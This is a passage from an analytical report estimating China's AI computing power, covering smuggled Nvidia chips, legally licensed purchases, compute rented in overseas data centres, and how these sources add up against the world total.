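The share of smuggling that has come to light affects the total more than any other input. Here is the calculation above with only that share changed:

| Assumed detection rate | Total through 2025 (H100e) |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1,530,000 |
| 25% | 610,000 |
| 33% | 460,000 |
| 60% | 255,000 |
| 80% | 190,000 |

Epoch AI's 90% interval for this method is 180,000 to 1.6 million when every input varies. Varying only the detection rate produces a range that covers nearly all of that interval.

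Epoch AI had no data on how often chip smugglers are caught, so it based its estimate on detection rates of 25% for tax evasion and 33% for corporate fraud, and settled on a median of about 25%. It expects a higher rate than for some other illicit trades because detecting a scheme is easier than intercepting a shipment. Investigators who catch a repeat chip smuggler can trace the earlier orders, whereas a parcel of drugs that customs misses is probably lost for good.

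That is a sensible argument for a rate above that of drug smuggling, but it doesn't favour 25% over, say, 40%. Tax authorities can audit taxpayers at random to see how much evasion their ordinary checks missed. Nobody has tried to locate a random sample of exported AI chips, although the proposed chips that can prove their location would make that easier.

Epoch AI gives the range as 10% to 80% in the main text but 10% to 60% in a note. The model probably used the range in the note, which is given with a median of 24.5%. That is the square root of 10 times 60, which is where the median would fall if the input followed a lognormal distribution (a bell curve on a logarithmic scale), as other inputs in Epoch AI's model do. The discrepancy matters only at the low end, where it changes the total from 190,000 to 255,000.

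Researchers who study hidden populations sometimes estimate a detection rate from the overlap between two lists. If prosecutors find 20 schemes, journalists find 20, and 10 appear on both lists, each group has found about half of the schemes, so there are about 40 in total. This works only if the two groups search independently and the researcher can match the cases. Searches for chip smuggling aren't independent, because reporters read indictments and prosecutors read the news. Matching cases is also difficult. Epoch AI can't tell how many of the servers that the *Financial Times* found on sale in China in mid-2025 were the same ones that prosecutors later listed in the Super Micro case.

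The rate also changes over time. The alleged Super Micro scheme began around October 2023 and prosecutors announced charges in March 2026, so more cases from 2024 and 2025 will probably emerge. A new case raises the estimated total only if it is bigger than the model's allowance for undetected smuggling. Otherwise, it moves chips from the undetected part of the estimate to the detected part.

According to a November 2026 claim reported by The Information and cited by Grunewald, Megaspeed executive Alice Huang helped arrange shipments of at least $7.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips. The report is based on two people who know her. Chinese companies reportedly moved about 240,000 banned chips into China this way, more than half of the 466,000 in Epoch AI's central estimate for 2024 and 2025. If the claim is accurate and overlaps little with the known cases, either investigators have now found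 most of the smuggling or 466,000 is too low. The overlap is unknown, and prosecutors have not charged Huang.

### Counting dealers instead of cases

Epoch AI's second method starts with sellers inside China, where selling these chips is legal and dealers advertise. In the summer of 2024, the *Wall Street Journal* found more than 70 distributors and reached 25 of them. The *New York Times* found nearly 100 stores claiming to sell the chips and spoke to 11. One vendor told the *Times* that companies ordered 200 or 300 chips at a time, and another described an order of 2,000.

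Epoch AI assumed that between 38 and 150 vendors each sold between 204 and 12,000 chips in 2024. Multiplying the midpoints on a logarithmic scale, about 75 vendors and 1,600 chips each, gives 120,000 chips. Some buyers import chips without a vendor, so Epoch AI divided this figure by the share of chips it thinks pass through vendors, with a median of 82%, to get about 146,000. Before that adjustment, the low ends of both ranges give fewer than 8,000 chips, and the high ends give 1.8 million.

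The width of the final range depends partly on how the simulation draws vendors' sales figures. Applying one draw to every vendor lets a bad draw distort the whole market, while drawing separately for each vendor makes the range implausibly narrow because high and low draws cancel out. Epoch AI compromised by combining variation shared across the market with variation specific to each vendor.

Epoch AI had less reporting for 2025 and widened its range for the number of vendors to between 20 and 200. It also allowed for larger sales from April to July, when Nvidia couldn't sell the H20 in China. The *Financial Times* reported more than $1 billion in smuggled chips during those months, about $400 million of it through one seller. Epoch AI converts the $1 billion to roughly 44,000 H100 equivalents. The United States later lifted the H20 restriction, but China then restricted H20 imports, and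 it is unclear whether smuggling picked up again.

CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) tried to count the same market more directly. It found 132 listings for restricted chips on three Chinese online marketplaces. Stated stock averaged about 1,200 chips per server listing and 400 per single-card listing. Together, the listings implied that about 100,000 H100s were on offer in December 2024. CNAS called the data patchy and probably unreliable. Two brokers can advertise the same servers, and a seller can list chips before having any. The count also covers only the stock on one date, and that stock could turn over several times in a year or hardly at all.

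### Why three estimates are not three confirmations

Using the dealer method, Epoch AI estimates that a median of 700,000 H100 equivalents (H100e) were smuggled into China through 2025, with a range of 230,000 to 2.3 million. It combines this with the estimate of 530,000 from alleged cases, giving more weight to the cases, and gets 660,000, with a 90% interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. That would be about a third of China's compute at the time.

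The blend is higher than the weights would suggest because Epoch AI averages individual draws from the simulations, and both distributions have a few very high values that pull the averages up. Averaging the two medians, with more weight on the cases, would give less than 615,000.

Averaging also narrows the interval, so the blend's lower bound of 290,000 is above the lower bounds of both methods. The narrowing is justified only to the extent that the two methods' errors are independent. Five of the twelve cases count as evidence for both methods, and both rely on some of the same newspaper investigations, so the true uncertainty is probably wider than the published interval.

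Two other estimates are close to Epoch AI's. CNAS estimated that about 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024, and Aqib Zakaria of the newsletter ChinaTalk extended the work to 2025. Epoch AI's comparison uses slightly different CNAS figures, taken from its published code.

| Estimate | Year | Chips | H100e | 90% interval (H100e) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 136,000 | 103,000 | 13,000–599,000 |
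| Epoch AI | 2024 | 169,000 | 159,000 | 64,000–419,000 |
| ChinaTalk | 2025 | 216,000 | 312,000 | 176,000–565,000 |
| Epoch AI | 2025 | 280,000 | 480,000 | 189,000–1,289,000 |

Over the two years, Epoch AI estimates 23% more chips than CNAS and ChinaTalk combined, but 47% more compute, because it assumes a larger share of more powerful chips. For 2024, it assumed that 83% of smuggled chips were H100s or H200s, while CNAS assumed 67%; in both estimates, the rest were older A100s. For 2025, it assumed that about half were Blackwells, a larger share than ChinaTalk assumed. An A100 counts as about 0.3 H100e and a B200 as about 2.3, so estimates with the same number of chips can differ widely in compute.

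The agreement among the three estimates is only weak evidence that they are right. ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure for 2024. Epoch AI took its ranges for vendors and sales in 2024 from CNAS, so the result from those ranges, about 146,000 chips, is close to the CNAS estimate. Analysts who worked on the two earlier estimates also commented on Epoch AI's work. If the newspapers overcounted dealers by a factor of two in 2024, all three estimates would be affected.

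Epoch AI's main independent contribution is the evidence from indictments. The Super Micro charges came nine months after the CNAS report, so CNAS could not have fitted its model to them. The charges make large-scale smuggling more credible, but they aren't enough to determine whether the total is closer to 400,000 or 800,000 H100e.

Epoch AI's estimate stops at the end of 2025, and the trend since then is unclear. The US government has approved H200 sales, which should make smuggling less profitable if Chinese buyers can get those chips. Investigators have also disrupted several large operations.

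### The gap in Malaysia's trade records

Every legal shipment between two countries should appear in both countries' trade records, as an export in one and an import in the other. Analysts call these paired records mirror statistics and look for gaps between them. In 2024 and 2025, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. In *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, Juniewicz describes this gap as consistent with smuggling, which is a weaker claim than saying smuggling caused it.

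Smuggling would produce a gap in this direction. A smuggler has good reason to mislead Malaysian customs about what a crate holds or where it is going, but less reason to mislead Chinese customs, since Chinese law doesn't forbid the trade in these chips. There are innocent explanations too:

- **Routing:** A server made in Malaysia may travel through Singapore or Hong Kong. Malaysia may then record an export to Singapore, while China, which records imports by country of origin, counts the server as Malaysian.
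- **Classification:** One customs office may enter a machine as a server and the other as computer parts.
- **Free zones:** Export figures can leave out goods that only pass through a free-trade zone.
- **Price and timing:** Import values usually include freight and insurance, and goods shipped in December may arrive in January.

Differences in price and timing are too small to explain a sixfold gap over two years. Routing could explain much more. Malaysia is a major hub for making AI servers (TrendForce, *Malaysia’s AI Chip Curbs Shake Server Supply Chains*), so it has plenty of legitimate machines to export. One test is whether a similar gap existed before October 2022, when there was little reason to smuggle. Another is whether Malaysia recorded unusually large server exports to Singapore and Hong Kong in the same months.

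Trade records also don't list the processor in each server, so the $3.8 billion may include ordinary servers and servers with legally sold H20s.

If the whole $3.2 billion gap were restricted chips, it would represent about 130,000 H100e at $25,000 each, the manufacturer's price that Epoch AI uses for H100s. At the lower price implied by Epoch AI's Super Micro figures, it would represent 180,000. Neither number can be added to the 660,000, because that total is meant to cover smuggling by every route, including Malaysia.

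Two seizures show how smuggling could create such a gap. In June 2026, Malaysian customs officers at Kuala Lumpur airport stopped 72 servers worth S$16.7 million (about $13 million) that the shipper had declared as "computer components" (The Straits Times, *Malaysian Customs seizes AI chips worth $16.7m at Kuala Lumpur airport*, 2026). In October, officers intercepted another $12.2 million worth of servers, declared as electric components (Fortune, *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips*, 2026). Both shipments were bound for other places in Asia. If they had gone through, Malaysia would have recorded them as exports of components, not servers. Their combined value is less than 1% of the gap for 2024 and 2025.

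Taiwan's shipments of computer systems to Malaysia have also grown, from $3.4 million in March 2023 to $402 million in March 2024 and $1.87 billion in March 2025, according to Tom's Hardware. New data centres, server factories or onward smuggling could explain the increase, and import figures alone aren't enough to distinguish between them.

### Counting documents

A few smuggled chips appear in public records. C4ADS (2026), an organisation that investigates illicit networks, searched Chinese procurement notices from July 2025 to January 2026 and found that universities and research institutes had bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips, worth $1.7 million. It also found 50 shipments of restricted chips, worth about $13.4 million, in trade data for 2023 to 2025. These shipments went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China.

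At $25,000 a chip, $13.4 million would buy fewer than 540 chips, or about eleven per shipment. Adding the 56 chips from procurement notices brings the total to about 600, or roughly 0.13% of Epoch AI's figure of 466,000.

C4ADS thinks its findings almost certainly understate the true volume. The procurement search covered about six months, and the researchers counted a chip only if the document named it. Such a search would miss servers that a smuggler declared as components. The count can't be scaled up to estimate the total, because nobody knows what fraction of smuggled chips appears in public documents by name.

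Documents are better evidence of who ends up with the chips. Most of the institutions C4ADS identified have ties to China's government and defence industry. Grunewald cites Chinese financing filings in which Moonshot AI, the developer of the Kimi models, rents banned Nvidia servers inside China from a drone distributor. Moonshot disputes the filings.

### Counting the chips at Megaspeed

A physical inventory doesn't require an estimate of the detection rate, because the inspector counts missing chips by subtracting the chips on site from those the company bought. Nvidia did this at Megaspeed in late 2025, at the American government's request. Megaspeed, which rents chips to Chinese firms, had reportedly imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips since 2023, worth at least $4.6 billion. Nvidia found about 86,000 of them. The remaining 50,000 are the ones in Epoch AI's table.

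Missing chips are not necessarily in China. Nvidia later said that it had visited more Megaspeed warehouses and identified "substantially" all of the chips, and Jensen Huang has said that the company "counted every one". Nvidia has not said how many it found in those warehouses. It also has an interest in the answer, because it sold chips to Megaspeed and has lobbied to sell more to China. Grunewald reports that Nvidia told American officials it had visited eight data-centre operators, but that two of them said they did not have Megaspeed's servers.

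Megaspeed has categorically denied smuggling chips. In November 2026 it announced its own inventory audit, and Malaysia began investigating whether a Megaspeed subsidiary had re-exported hardware, according to Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes*. Evertiq's *US confirms criminal export control investigation into Megaspeed* (2026) reports that the US Justice Department is leading the investigation and that American authorities say Nvidia stopped selling to the company in June 2025.

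The dispute over Megaspeed has a large effect on the total estimate because the model divides the number of alleged chips by the detection rate. At a detection rate of 25%, the midpoint calculation gives 610,000 H100e if half of the missing Megaspeed chips reached China, about 430,000 if none did, and about 790,000 if all of them did. A full list of serial numbers and locations from Nvidia would probably narrow the estimate more than any refinement of the simulation.

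Inspectors who only count servers can also miss smuggling. Prosecutors allege that in December 2025 Sun helped stage "dummy" servers for an American export official who had come to check on stored machines, when the real ones were already in China.

Epoch AI treated Super Micro and Megaspeed as separate cases because they appeared to involve different buyers and suppliers. *DOJ links Megaspeed to multibillion-dollar Nvidia-chip smuggling scheme* (Farrell, 2026) reports that prosecutors, in new charges from December 2026, allege that Liaw told a broker to buy more than 1,000 servers for Megaspeed through a Japanese front company. At eight chips per server, a common configuration, 1,000 servers would hold 8,000 chips, or about 18,000 H100e if all were B200s. If those servers are part of both the $2.5 billion and the 50,000 missing chips, Epoch AI counted them twice. But if Megaspeed received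 them on top of the 136,000 chips in its known imports, Nvidia's audit started from too low a total, and more chips may be missing than the 50,000 Nvidia first failed to find.

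## How much computing power does China buy under licence or rent abroad?

Chinese companies also obtain American computing power legally, by buying chips that the rules allow and by renting chips in data centres abroad. They probably rent more than they buy. In the spring of 2026, ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimated that China had legally bought about 460,000 H100e of foreign AI chips since 2020 and was renting about 1,026,000 H100e. The estimate for purchases comes largely from the sellers' public filings and has a 90% interval of 395,000 to 570,000. The estimate for rentals is much less certain, with a range of 600,000 to 1.8 million.

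### Legal purchases before the H200

| Chip | Sold to China | Chips | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100 | 2020 to October 2022 | 198,000 | 62,000 |
| Nvidia A800 | Until October 2023 | 121,000 | 38,000 |
| Nvidia H800 | Until October 2023 | 116,000 | 116,000 |
| Nvidia H20 | Until April 2025 | 1,495,000 | 224,000 |
| AMD MI250X and MI308X | Various | 35,500 | 22,000 |
| Total | | about 1,966,000 | about 463,000 |

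The H20 makes up three quarters of the chips but less than half of the compute. It is also one of the easiest to count, because Nvidia designed it for the Chinese market, as it did the A800 and H800. The A100 was sold worldwide, so its figures are the least certain. The H200 is hard to count for the same reason.

The figure in the AMD row looks too high. ChinaTalk calls the MI308X AMD's equivalent of the H20 but counts each one as having more than four times as much compute. Applying the H20's conversion rate to the MI308X would lower the overall total by less than 4%.

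### From application to delivery

None of these figures includes the H200, which President Trump cleared for sale in December 2025. BIS licensing records, an unusually good source, cover the H200 and AMD's comparable MI325X from December 2025 to May 2026. The chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee used his legal authority to publish them on 19 November 2026, as the committee announced in *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026).

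| Stage | Number | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Applied for | 3,444,160 | May 2026 |
| Approved | 879,868 | May 2026 |
| Shipped | "very few" | July 2026 |
| Arrived in mainland China | about 40,000 (H200 only) | November 2026 |
| Installed | No published figure | |

J News Network's *House panel releases records* (2026) gives the exact counts and the July remark, which Jeffrey Kessler of the Commerce Department made to the same committee. That account is based on the committee's documents and Reuters reporting. The estimate of arrivals is Grunewald's.

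Licence applications are a poor guide to expected deliveries. On 19 December 2025, eleven days after Trump's announcement, Nvidia asked to export 445,000 H200s to Tencent alone. BIS approved 150,000 chips for Tencent and its subsidiaries. Even that was twice the cap of 75,000 chips per customer that officials had reportedly set, according to King (2026) in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*. Either the cap applied to each subsidiary separately or BIS did not follow it.

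A licence only permits a sale, so approvals do not show how many chips China bought. BIS marked the approved licences in the released records "Approved, not shipped", and EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) points out that the documents do not confirm any deliveries. Nvidia has since said that it received some licences but stopped shipping H200s to China.

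Export approvals greatly overstate the computing power China has received under licence. An H200 equals one H100e, and no chip that qualifies under the January 2026 rule can exceed about 1.3 H100e, so the approved chips amount to between 0.88 and 1.17 million H100e. That is at least as much as Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce in all of 2026, whereas the 40,000 H200s that arrived equal less than 5% of that expected output. The comparison between approvals and deliveries isn't exact, because Grunewald's estimate leaves out AMD's chips and BIS may have approved more sales after May, but neither is likely to explain a 22-fold difference.

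The same problem affects forecasts based on what the rules allow. Early in 2026, TIME cited a CNAS report that found the January rule could give Chinese companies access to 890,000 H200s. The approvals came very close to that number, perhaps partly by chance, since they include AMD chips, but as a prediction of deliveries the figure would have been about twenty times too high.

A chip that has arrived may not be running. It may be in a warehouse, waiting for power, or on its way to another buyer. The House Foreign Affairs Committee noted that Nvidia's licence applications relied on some firms that the committee described as possible fronts for chip smuggling, so a legal shipment could also end up somewhere other than the address on the licence.

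### Beijing's own limits

Chinese demand for foreign chips used to be easy to take for granted. TIME quotes DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng as saying in July 2024 that money had never been his company's problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem". In December 2025, the *South China Morning Post* reported that ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, planned to spend about $14 billion on Nvidia chips in 2026 if Nvidia was allowed to sell them in China. At the 2024 H100 price of $28,000, that would buy about 500,000 chips, twelve times the number of H200s that Grunewald thinks reached all of China.

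Noah Tan of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace writes that the Chinese government has required technology companies to use more Chinese chips and responded to the H200 offer without enthusiasm (Tan, *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute*, 2026). By May 2026 Beijing was reportedly considering import restrictions of its own. Tan thinks access to rented chips is one reason Beijing sees less need to buy American ones.

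The small number of H200s in China could be the result of American conditions, Chinese pressure on buyers or Nvidia's own decision to stop. The licensing records show what sellers asked for and what BIS allowed, but not why buyers held back, so they can't distinguish between these causes.

### Whose compute is it?

"China's compute" can mean the chips located in China, the chips that Chinese companies own or the chips that they use. This ambiguity is less often a problem for bought chips than for rented ones. For example, a server that Megaspeed, the Singapore company whose missing chips came up in the previous section, keeps in Malaysia and rents to Alibaba is outside China but used by a Chinese company.

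| Counting by | Country credited with the server |
|---|---|
| Location | Malaysia |
| Owner | Singapore |
| User | China |

A licensed H200 that Alibaba installs in Hangzhou counts as Chinese in all three rows, and so does a smuggled chip in Shenzhen owned by a local company. The Megaspeed server counts as Chinese only when chips are counted by user.

Ownership is harder to establish than the table suggests. Alibaba reportedly lent Megaspeed money and took its Malaysian business as collateral. When *New York Times* reporters visited the Singapore office in 2025, they found two employees and learned that most of the directors were in China. Grunewald remarks that it almost looks as if Megaspeed were a Chinese company or Alibaba owned the chips. Ownership affected legality as well as the statistics, since renting out the chips was generally legal only if neither their owner nor its ultimate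 parent was headquartered in China.

A comparison of two countries' computing power is misleading if it counts one country's chips by location and the other's by user. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (2026) does this when it compares the compute installed in the United States with all the compute available to Chinese firms. The comparison leaves out chips that American companies run in Europe or Asia, which makes the American lead look smaller. If a Chinese firm rents chips in Virginia, they count towards both countries' totals.

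### Why outsiders cannot see rented chips

When Taiwan exports a server to Malaysia, both countries' customs offices may record the shipment correctly. When Alibaba then uses that server from China, no goods cross a border, so the mirror statistics that might expose a smuggled server show no gap.

Cloud providers know much more, because they have the contracts, the invoices and the number of chips each customer has reserved. They could also monitor what customers run on those chips, but generally say they don't, partly to protect privacy, according to Tan. ChinaTalk asked all four major American cloud providers what share of their compute served companies based in China, and none would answer. King was not aware of any provider that shared the figure even with the US government.

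The providers' records may also be incomplete, because a Chinese customer can rent through a shell company, hide its internet address or divide its work among several providers so that each sees only part of it.

Chinese firms can also rent from data centres in the United States. Tan thinks they probably do, though he finds much less information about this than about rentals in Southeast Asia. He suspects Chinese firms prefer third countries because the US government has more power to collect intelligence at home.

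### Building an estimate from known deals

ChinaTalk first estimated a range of sizes for each cluster that Chinese companies have had built for them abroad. The most important is in Johor, in southern Malaysia, where the American cloud company Oracle serves ByteDance. Others are part of Tencent and Alibaba projects around Southeast Asia. ChinaTalk then added ranges for data centres in America, Europe and the rest of Asia, based on tender documents and press reports, and multiplied by a factor to account for undiscovered access. A Monte Carlo simulation using these ranges produced the median of 1,026,000 H100e.

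Press reports give a precise size for only a few deals. INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up, used about 2,300 Blackwell chips through an Indonesian data centre, and Tencent agreed to pay a Japanese provider $1.2 billion for access to 15,000 B200s. At about 2.3 H100 equivalents per chip, INF Tech's deal comes to some 5,000 H100 equivalents and Tencent's to some 34,000. Together they make up less than 4% of ChinaTalk's median.

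Many deals come with a price but no chip count, and estimating the count from the price can produce large errors. Tencent's contract works out at $80,000 a chip, twice the assumed purchase price of a B300, presumably because it covers several years of power, buildings and profit as well as hardware. TechRepublic's *ByteDance’s $2.5B AI Chip Deal Tests US Export Controls* describes another arrangement in Malaysia. The $2.5 billion would cover about 31,000 chips if it is a rental bill like Tencent's, or about 62,000 if it is the cost of the hardware at $40,000 a chip.

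### Working down from all the chips in the world

King approached the question from the other end, starting with every AI chip sold and removing those that Chinese companies could not be renting.

| Step | Million H100e left |
|---|---|
| AI chips sold from 2022 to the end of 2025 | 20 |
| After removing sales to China and to companies that offer no cloud services | 16 |
| After removing data centres reserved for leading American AI laboratories | 11 |
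| After sorting through the remaining, mostly unnamed buyers | 9 |

Chinese companies could reach 9 million only by renting every chip on the commercial market, so that figure is an upper bound rather than an estimate. King added up the rentals that journalists and companies had reported to get a lower bound of 670,000. She thinks the true number is probably close to the lower bound if the reports are accurate.

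That conclusion assumes that the reports cover nearly everything. ChinaTalk's median would be correct if the deals in King's lower bound were about 65% of the total. At the 25% detection rate that Epoch AI uses for smuggling, the total would be 2.7 million. A higher rate is reasonable for rentals, because they were legal until November 2026 and companies had less reason to hide them. But ChinaTalk has heard many stories of Chinese customers approaching "neoclouds", smaller firms that specialise in renting out AI chips, and does not know how many of these firms agreed. Some reported deals may be for data centres still under construction, which would lower the estimate.

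Alibaba and ByteDance have trained their latest language models on Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia, Tan reports. ChinaTalk doubts that Chinese companies can use data centres abroad for large training runs, because of the delay in sending data to and from China. But the heavy traffic during training is between chips inside the data centre, so an extra fraction of a second on the link to China matters little. One reader of the ChinaTalk article suggested that China's restrictions on sending user data abroad were probably the bigger obstacle.

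### Where the figure of 2.8 million comes from

In October 2026, the *South China Morning Post* reported that China's remote access would grow from about 1 million H100e in 2026 to 2.8 million by the end of 2027. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), a Russian summary of the article, attributes these figures to the Institute for Progress, the Washington think tank whose estimate of Chinese chip production appeared earlier. The institute favours tighter limits on Chinese access to foreign clouds.

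It forecasts that China's compute from all sources will rise from 4.6 million to 8.8 million H100e. Rented chips would grow from 22% to 32% of the total and supply 43% of the increase. The forecast depends on data centres opening on time and on Chinese customers being allowed to use them.

The estimate for 2026 is almost the same as ChinaTalk's, but ChinaTalk published several months earlier. If both are right and count the same thing, rented capacity barely grew during the middle of 2026, which would be odd given the near tripling the following year. The definitions probably differ, or one of the estimates is wrong. King's figure adds little independent support, because she and ChinaTalk both relied heavily on press reports about Southeast Asia.

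### The BIS review of summer 2026

The US government began its own inquiry only after Chinese models improved. In July 2026 Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, which scored nearly as high on benchmarks as the newest systems from Anthropic and OpenAI. A senior White House official accused the company of illegally obtaining Nvidia's best chips and of using them remotely through an unnamed party in Thailand. Days later the BIS enforcement team began to review how Chinese AI companies gained access to Nvidia hardware abroad, according to *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026), which summarises a Bloomberg report.

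The team was drawing up one list of countries with black markets that moved restricted chips into China and another of countries where Chinese firms used such chips remotely. Separating the two makes sense for measurement, but listing countries does not measure how many chips are involved.

Stanciuc also reported doubts about whether BIS could regulate cloud services, because its powers developed around the movement of physical goods. The House of Representatives had passed a bill to give it that authority. The November rule instead required a licence to supply the chips to the data centre.

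### What the November 2026 rule should change

The rule should reduce China's compute when it is counted by user. If Alibaba can no longer rent a server in Malaysia, the server stays in Malaysia under the same owner, so China's totals by location and by owner do not change unless Chinese firms replace the lost compute at home.

The large known deals far exceed the processing performance at which a licence is required. INF Tech's chips have about seven times that threshold if they are B200s, and Tencent's 15,000 chips have 45 times the threshold. Splitting the work among smaller data centres would not help Chinese companies much. The threshold is about 760 H100s per data centre, so they would need more than 1,300 unconnected sites to rent the equivalent of a million H100s without crossing it. Hiding the customer's nationality looks like a far more practical way to avoid the requirement.

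The grace period for existing rentals ends around 17 February 2027. What happens next depends on how many licences BIS grants. The Institute for Progress made its forecast before the rule, which makes it a useful baseline:

| Outcome | Rented compute at the end of 2027 | China's total |
|---|---|---|
| No rule | 2.8 million H100e | 8.8 million |
| BIS allows existing rentals but no growth | 1.0 million | 7.0 million |
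| BIS ends all rentals | 0 | 6.0 million |

The second and third rows assume that the rule is fully effective and that nothing replaces the lost capacity, so they show the most the rule could achieve. If BIS licenses existing contracts, doing so could have a lasting effect, because Chinese customers have reserved much of the new capacity in Southeast Asia for five to seven years. A contract signed in 2025 might run until 2030 or later.

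Rhodium Group modelled a wider crackdown, in which the United States enforces its controls on remote access and smuggling and also withdraws the H200 licences. The American compute advantage in 2027 would then be twelvefold instead of sixfold, so Chinese firms would have half as much compute if the American total stayed the same. The model doesn't isolate the effect of the November rule, which would be smaller on its own.

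Chinese customers could also move to data centres inside the United States. In May, Tan warned that restricting only foreign data centres would encourage this, because BIS has limited power over chips that an American company buys and uses at home. Rhodium Group considers the possibility that Washington deliberately steers Chinese customers to the big American cloud companies. The amount of compute they rent would then barely fall, but the US government could measure it much more easily.

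The first signs of a fall could appear soon after the February deadline, in cancelled contracts or in cloud companies' accounts for the first quarter of 2027. A reliable fall in the estimates will take longer to appear and may never be easy to recognise. BIS put Megaspeed and six other Southeast Asian entities on the Entity List on 23 November, which gives other companies in the business a strong reason to keep quiet about Chinese customers. Fewer deals will reach the press even if just as many take place. An analyst who repeats ChinaTalk's calculation in late 2027 will find less rented compute whether or not the true amount has fallen, unless they raise the allowance for undiscovered deals.

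## How large is the gap when every source is added up?

ChinaTalk calculated that Chinese companies could use about 2.8 million H100e of AI compute in the spring of 2026, counting the chips China makes, buys legally, smuggles in and rents abroad. It compared this with the roughly 20 million H100e of AI chips sold worldwide, which puts China's share at 14%.

| Source | H100e | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
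| Chips made by Chinese companies | 904,000 | 560,000–1,100,000 |
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500–1,345,000 |
| Subtotal inside China | 1,816,000 | |
| Rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1,800,000 |
| Retired chips | Not deducted | |
| Total | 2,842,000 | 1.8–4.8 million |

Huawei accounts for 701,000 of the 904,000 H100e in the first row. Nine smaller designers supply the rest, mostly with weak chips. Alibaba's chip company, T-Head, has sold an estimated 470,000 chips, but at 0.15 H100e each they come to 70,500 H100e.

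Deducting worn-out chips would change little. Epoch AI puts the typical life of an AI chip at three to six years, so the chips most likely to have failed are the A100s that China bought between 2020 and 2022 and the A800s that followed. If all of them had failed, China's total would fall by about 100,000 H100e, or less than 4%. Emberson reports in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* that capacity grows 3.3-fold a year. At that rate, chips more than three years old make up only about 3% of the world's total, so deducting old chips from every country would leave China's share almost the same. Smuggled chips may fail sooner because Nvidia won't service them, but losing a third of those would reduce China's compute by only 5%.

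ChinaTalk's range of 1.8 to 4.8 million is 9% to 24% of the world's compute. Its limits are the sums of the four estimates' low ends and of their high ends, so the true total would be at either limit only if all four estimates were badly wrong in the same direction. If the errors were independent, they would partly cancel, and combining them as the square root of the sum of their squares gives a range of roughly 2.2 to 4.0 million, or 11% to 20%. They are probably not fully independent, because a surge in Chinese demand would raise both smuggling and rentals, while a company that can rent chips has less need to smuggle them.

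### Two checks on the total

ChinaTalk also published an estimate by Nick Corvino, who worked backwards from the compute China would need to train its models and serve them to users. He too arrived at about 2.8 million H100e. The two analysts worked separately and compared results only at the end, which makes their agreement better evidence than most in this field. But their estimates are closer than expected. If both had errors as large as ChinaTalk's interval implies, they would fall within 5% of each other only about one time in ten, even if neither was biased.

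A reader of ChinaTalk's article pointed to a Chinese government speech that put the country's AI compute at 1.59 million petaflops at the end of 2025. A petaflop is a thousand trillion operations per second. If the figure refers to 16-bit operations, it equals 1.6 million H100s, about a tenth less than ChinaTalk's subtotal for chips inside China. If it refers to 8-bit operations, it equals 800,000 H100s.

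### Why Epoch AI's figures are lower

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, a share that had fallen over time. This looks like a serious disagreement with ChinaTalk, but nearly all of it comes from what each one counts. Epoch AI included the Nvidia, AMD and Huawei chips that customers in mainland China had bought. It left out smuggled chips, chips rented abroad and the smaller Chinese designers. Adding those back, using ChinaTalk's figures, takes the share from one estimate to the other:

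| Chips counted | Running total (H100e) | Share of 20 million |
|---|---|---|
| Legal imports and Huawei's chips | 1,161,000 | 5.8% |
| Plus other Chinese designers | 1,364,000 | 6.8% |
| Plus smuggled chips | 1,816,000 | 9.1% |
| Plus chips rented abroad | 2,842,000 | 14.2% |

Leaving out rentals has a large effect because many AI companies own few chips. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Chip Owners* (2026) tracks ownership, not use, and notes that most leading AI developers don't own the chips they run. OpenAI and Anthropic get almost all their compute from cloud companies, so a ranking by ownership would greatly understate how much they use.

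The earlier lag calculation used shares of 72% for the United States and about 10% for China. Those shares come from a third dataset, which Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* describes as based on customs records. This dataset counts chips by location, so its 10% is closest to the table's 9.1% for chips inside China.

| China's share | Date | Stock or flow | Counts chips by | Smuggled chips | Rented chips |
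|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14% of the world | Spring 2026, against a world total for the end of 2025 | Stock | User | Included | Included |
| Just over 5% of the world | End of 2025 | Stock | Owner | Left out | Left out |
| About 10% of the world | 2022 to 2026 | Flow, accumulated | Location | Included if customs recorded them | Left out |
| 3.8% of Nvidia's output (Huawei only) | 2026 | Flow | Maker | Left out | Left out |

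The mismatched dates in the first row probably make China's share look too high. If the rental figure is for April 2026, it should be compared with the world total four months later than the one used. If that total kept growing at the past year's rate of 2.6-fold, it would be about 27 million by then, and China's rented chips would add less than 4 percentage points to its share instead of 5.

The American lead over China also depends on whether compute is counted by owner, location or user. Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's compute at the end of 2025, about fourteen times China's 5%. By location, the United States has seven times as much as China. By user, American companies lead by between five and six to one, assuming their share is between 72% of the world's compute and everything that Chinese companies don't use.

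The same ambiguity affects the estimate that smuggled chips make up about a third of China's compute. If the total included rented chips, the smuggled share would be little more than a fifth, based on Epoch AI's median estimate.

### Estimating national shares from customs records

In principle, the number of chips in a country is the number it has made, plus imports, minus exports. Epoch AI combines customs records from around the world with data on domestic production, because a Huawei chip installed in China never crosses a border. This method can include chips that a count by owner would miss, because Chinese customs may record a smuggled server that no company admits to owning.

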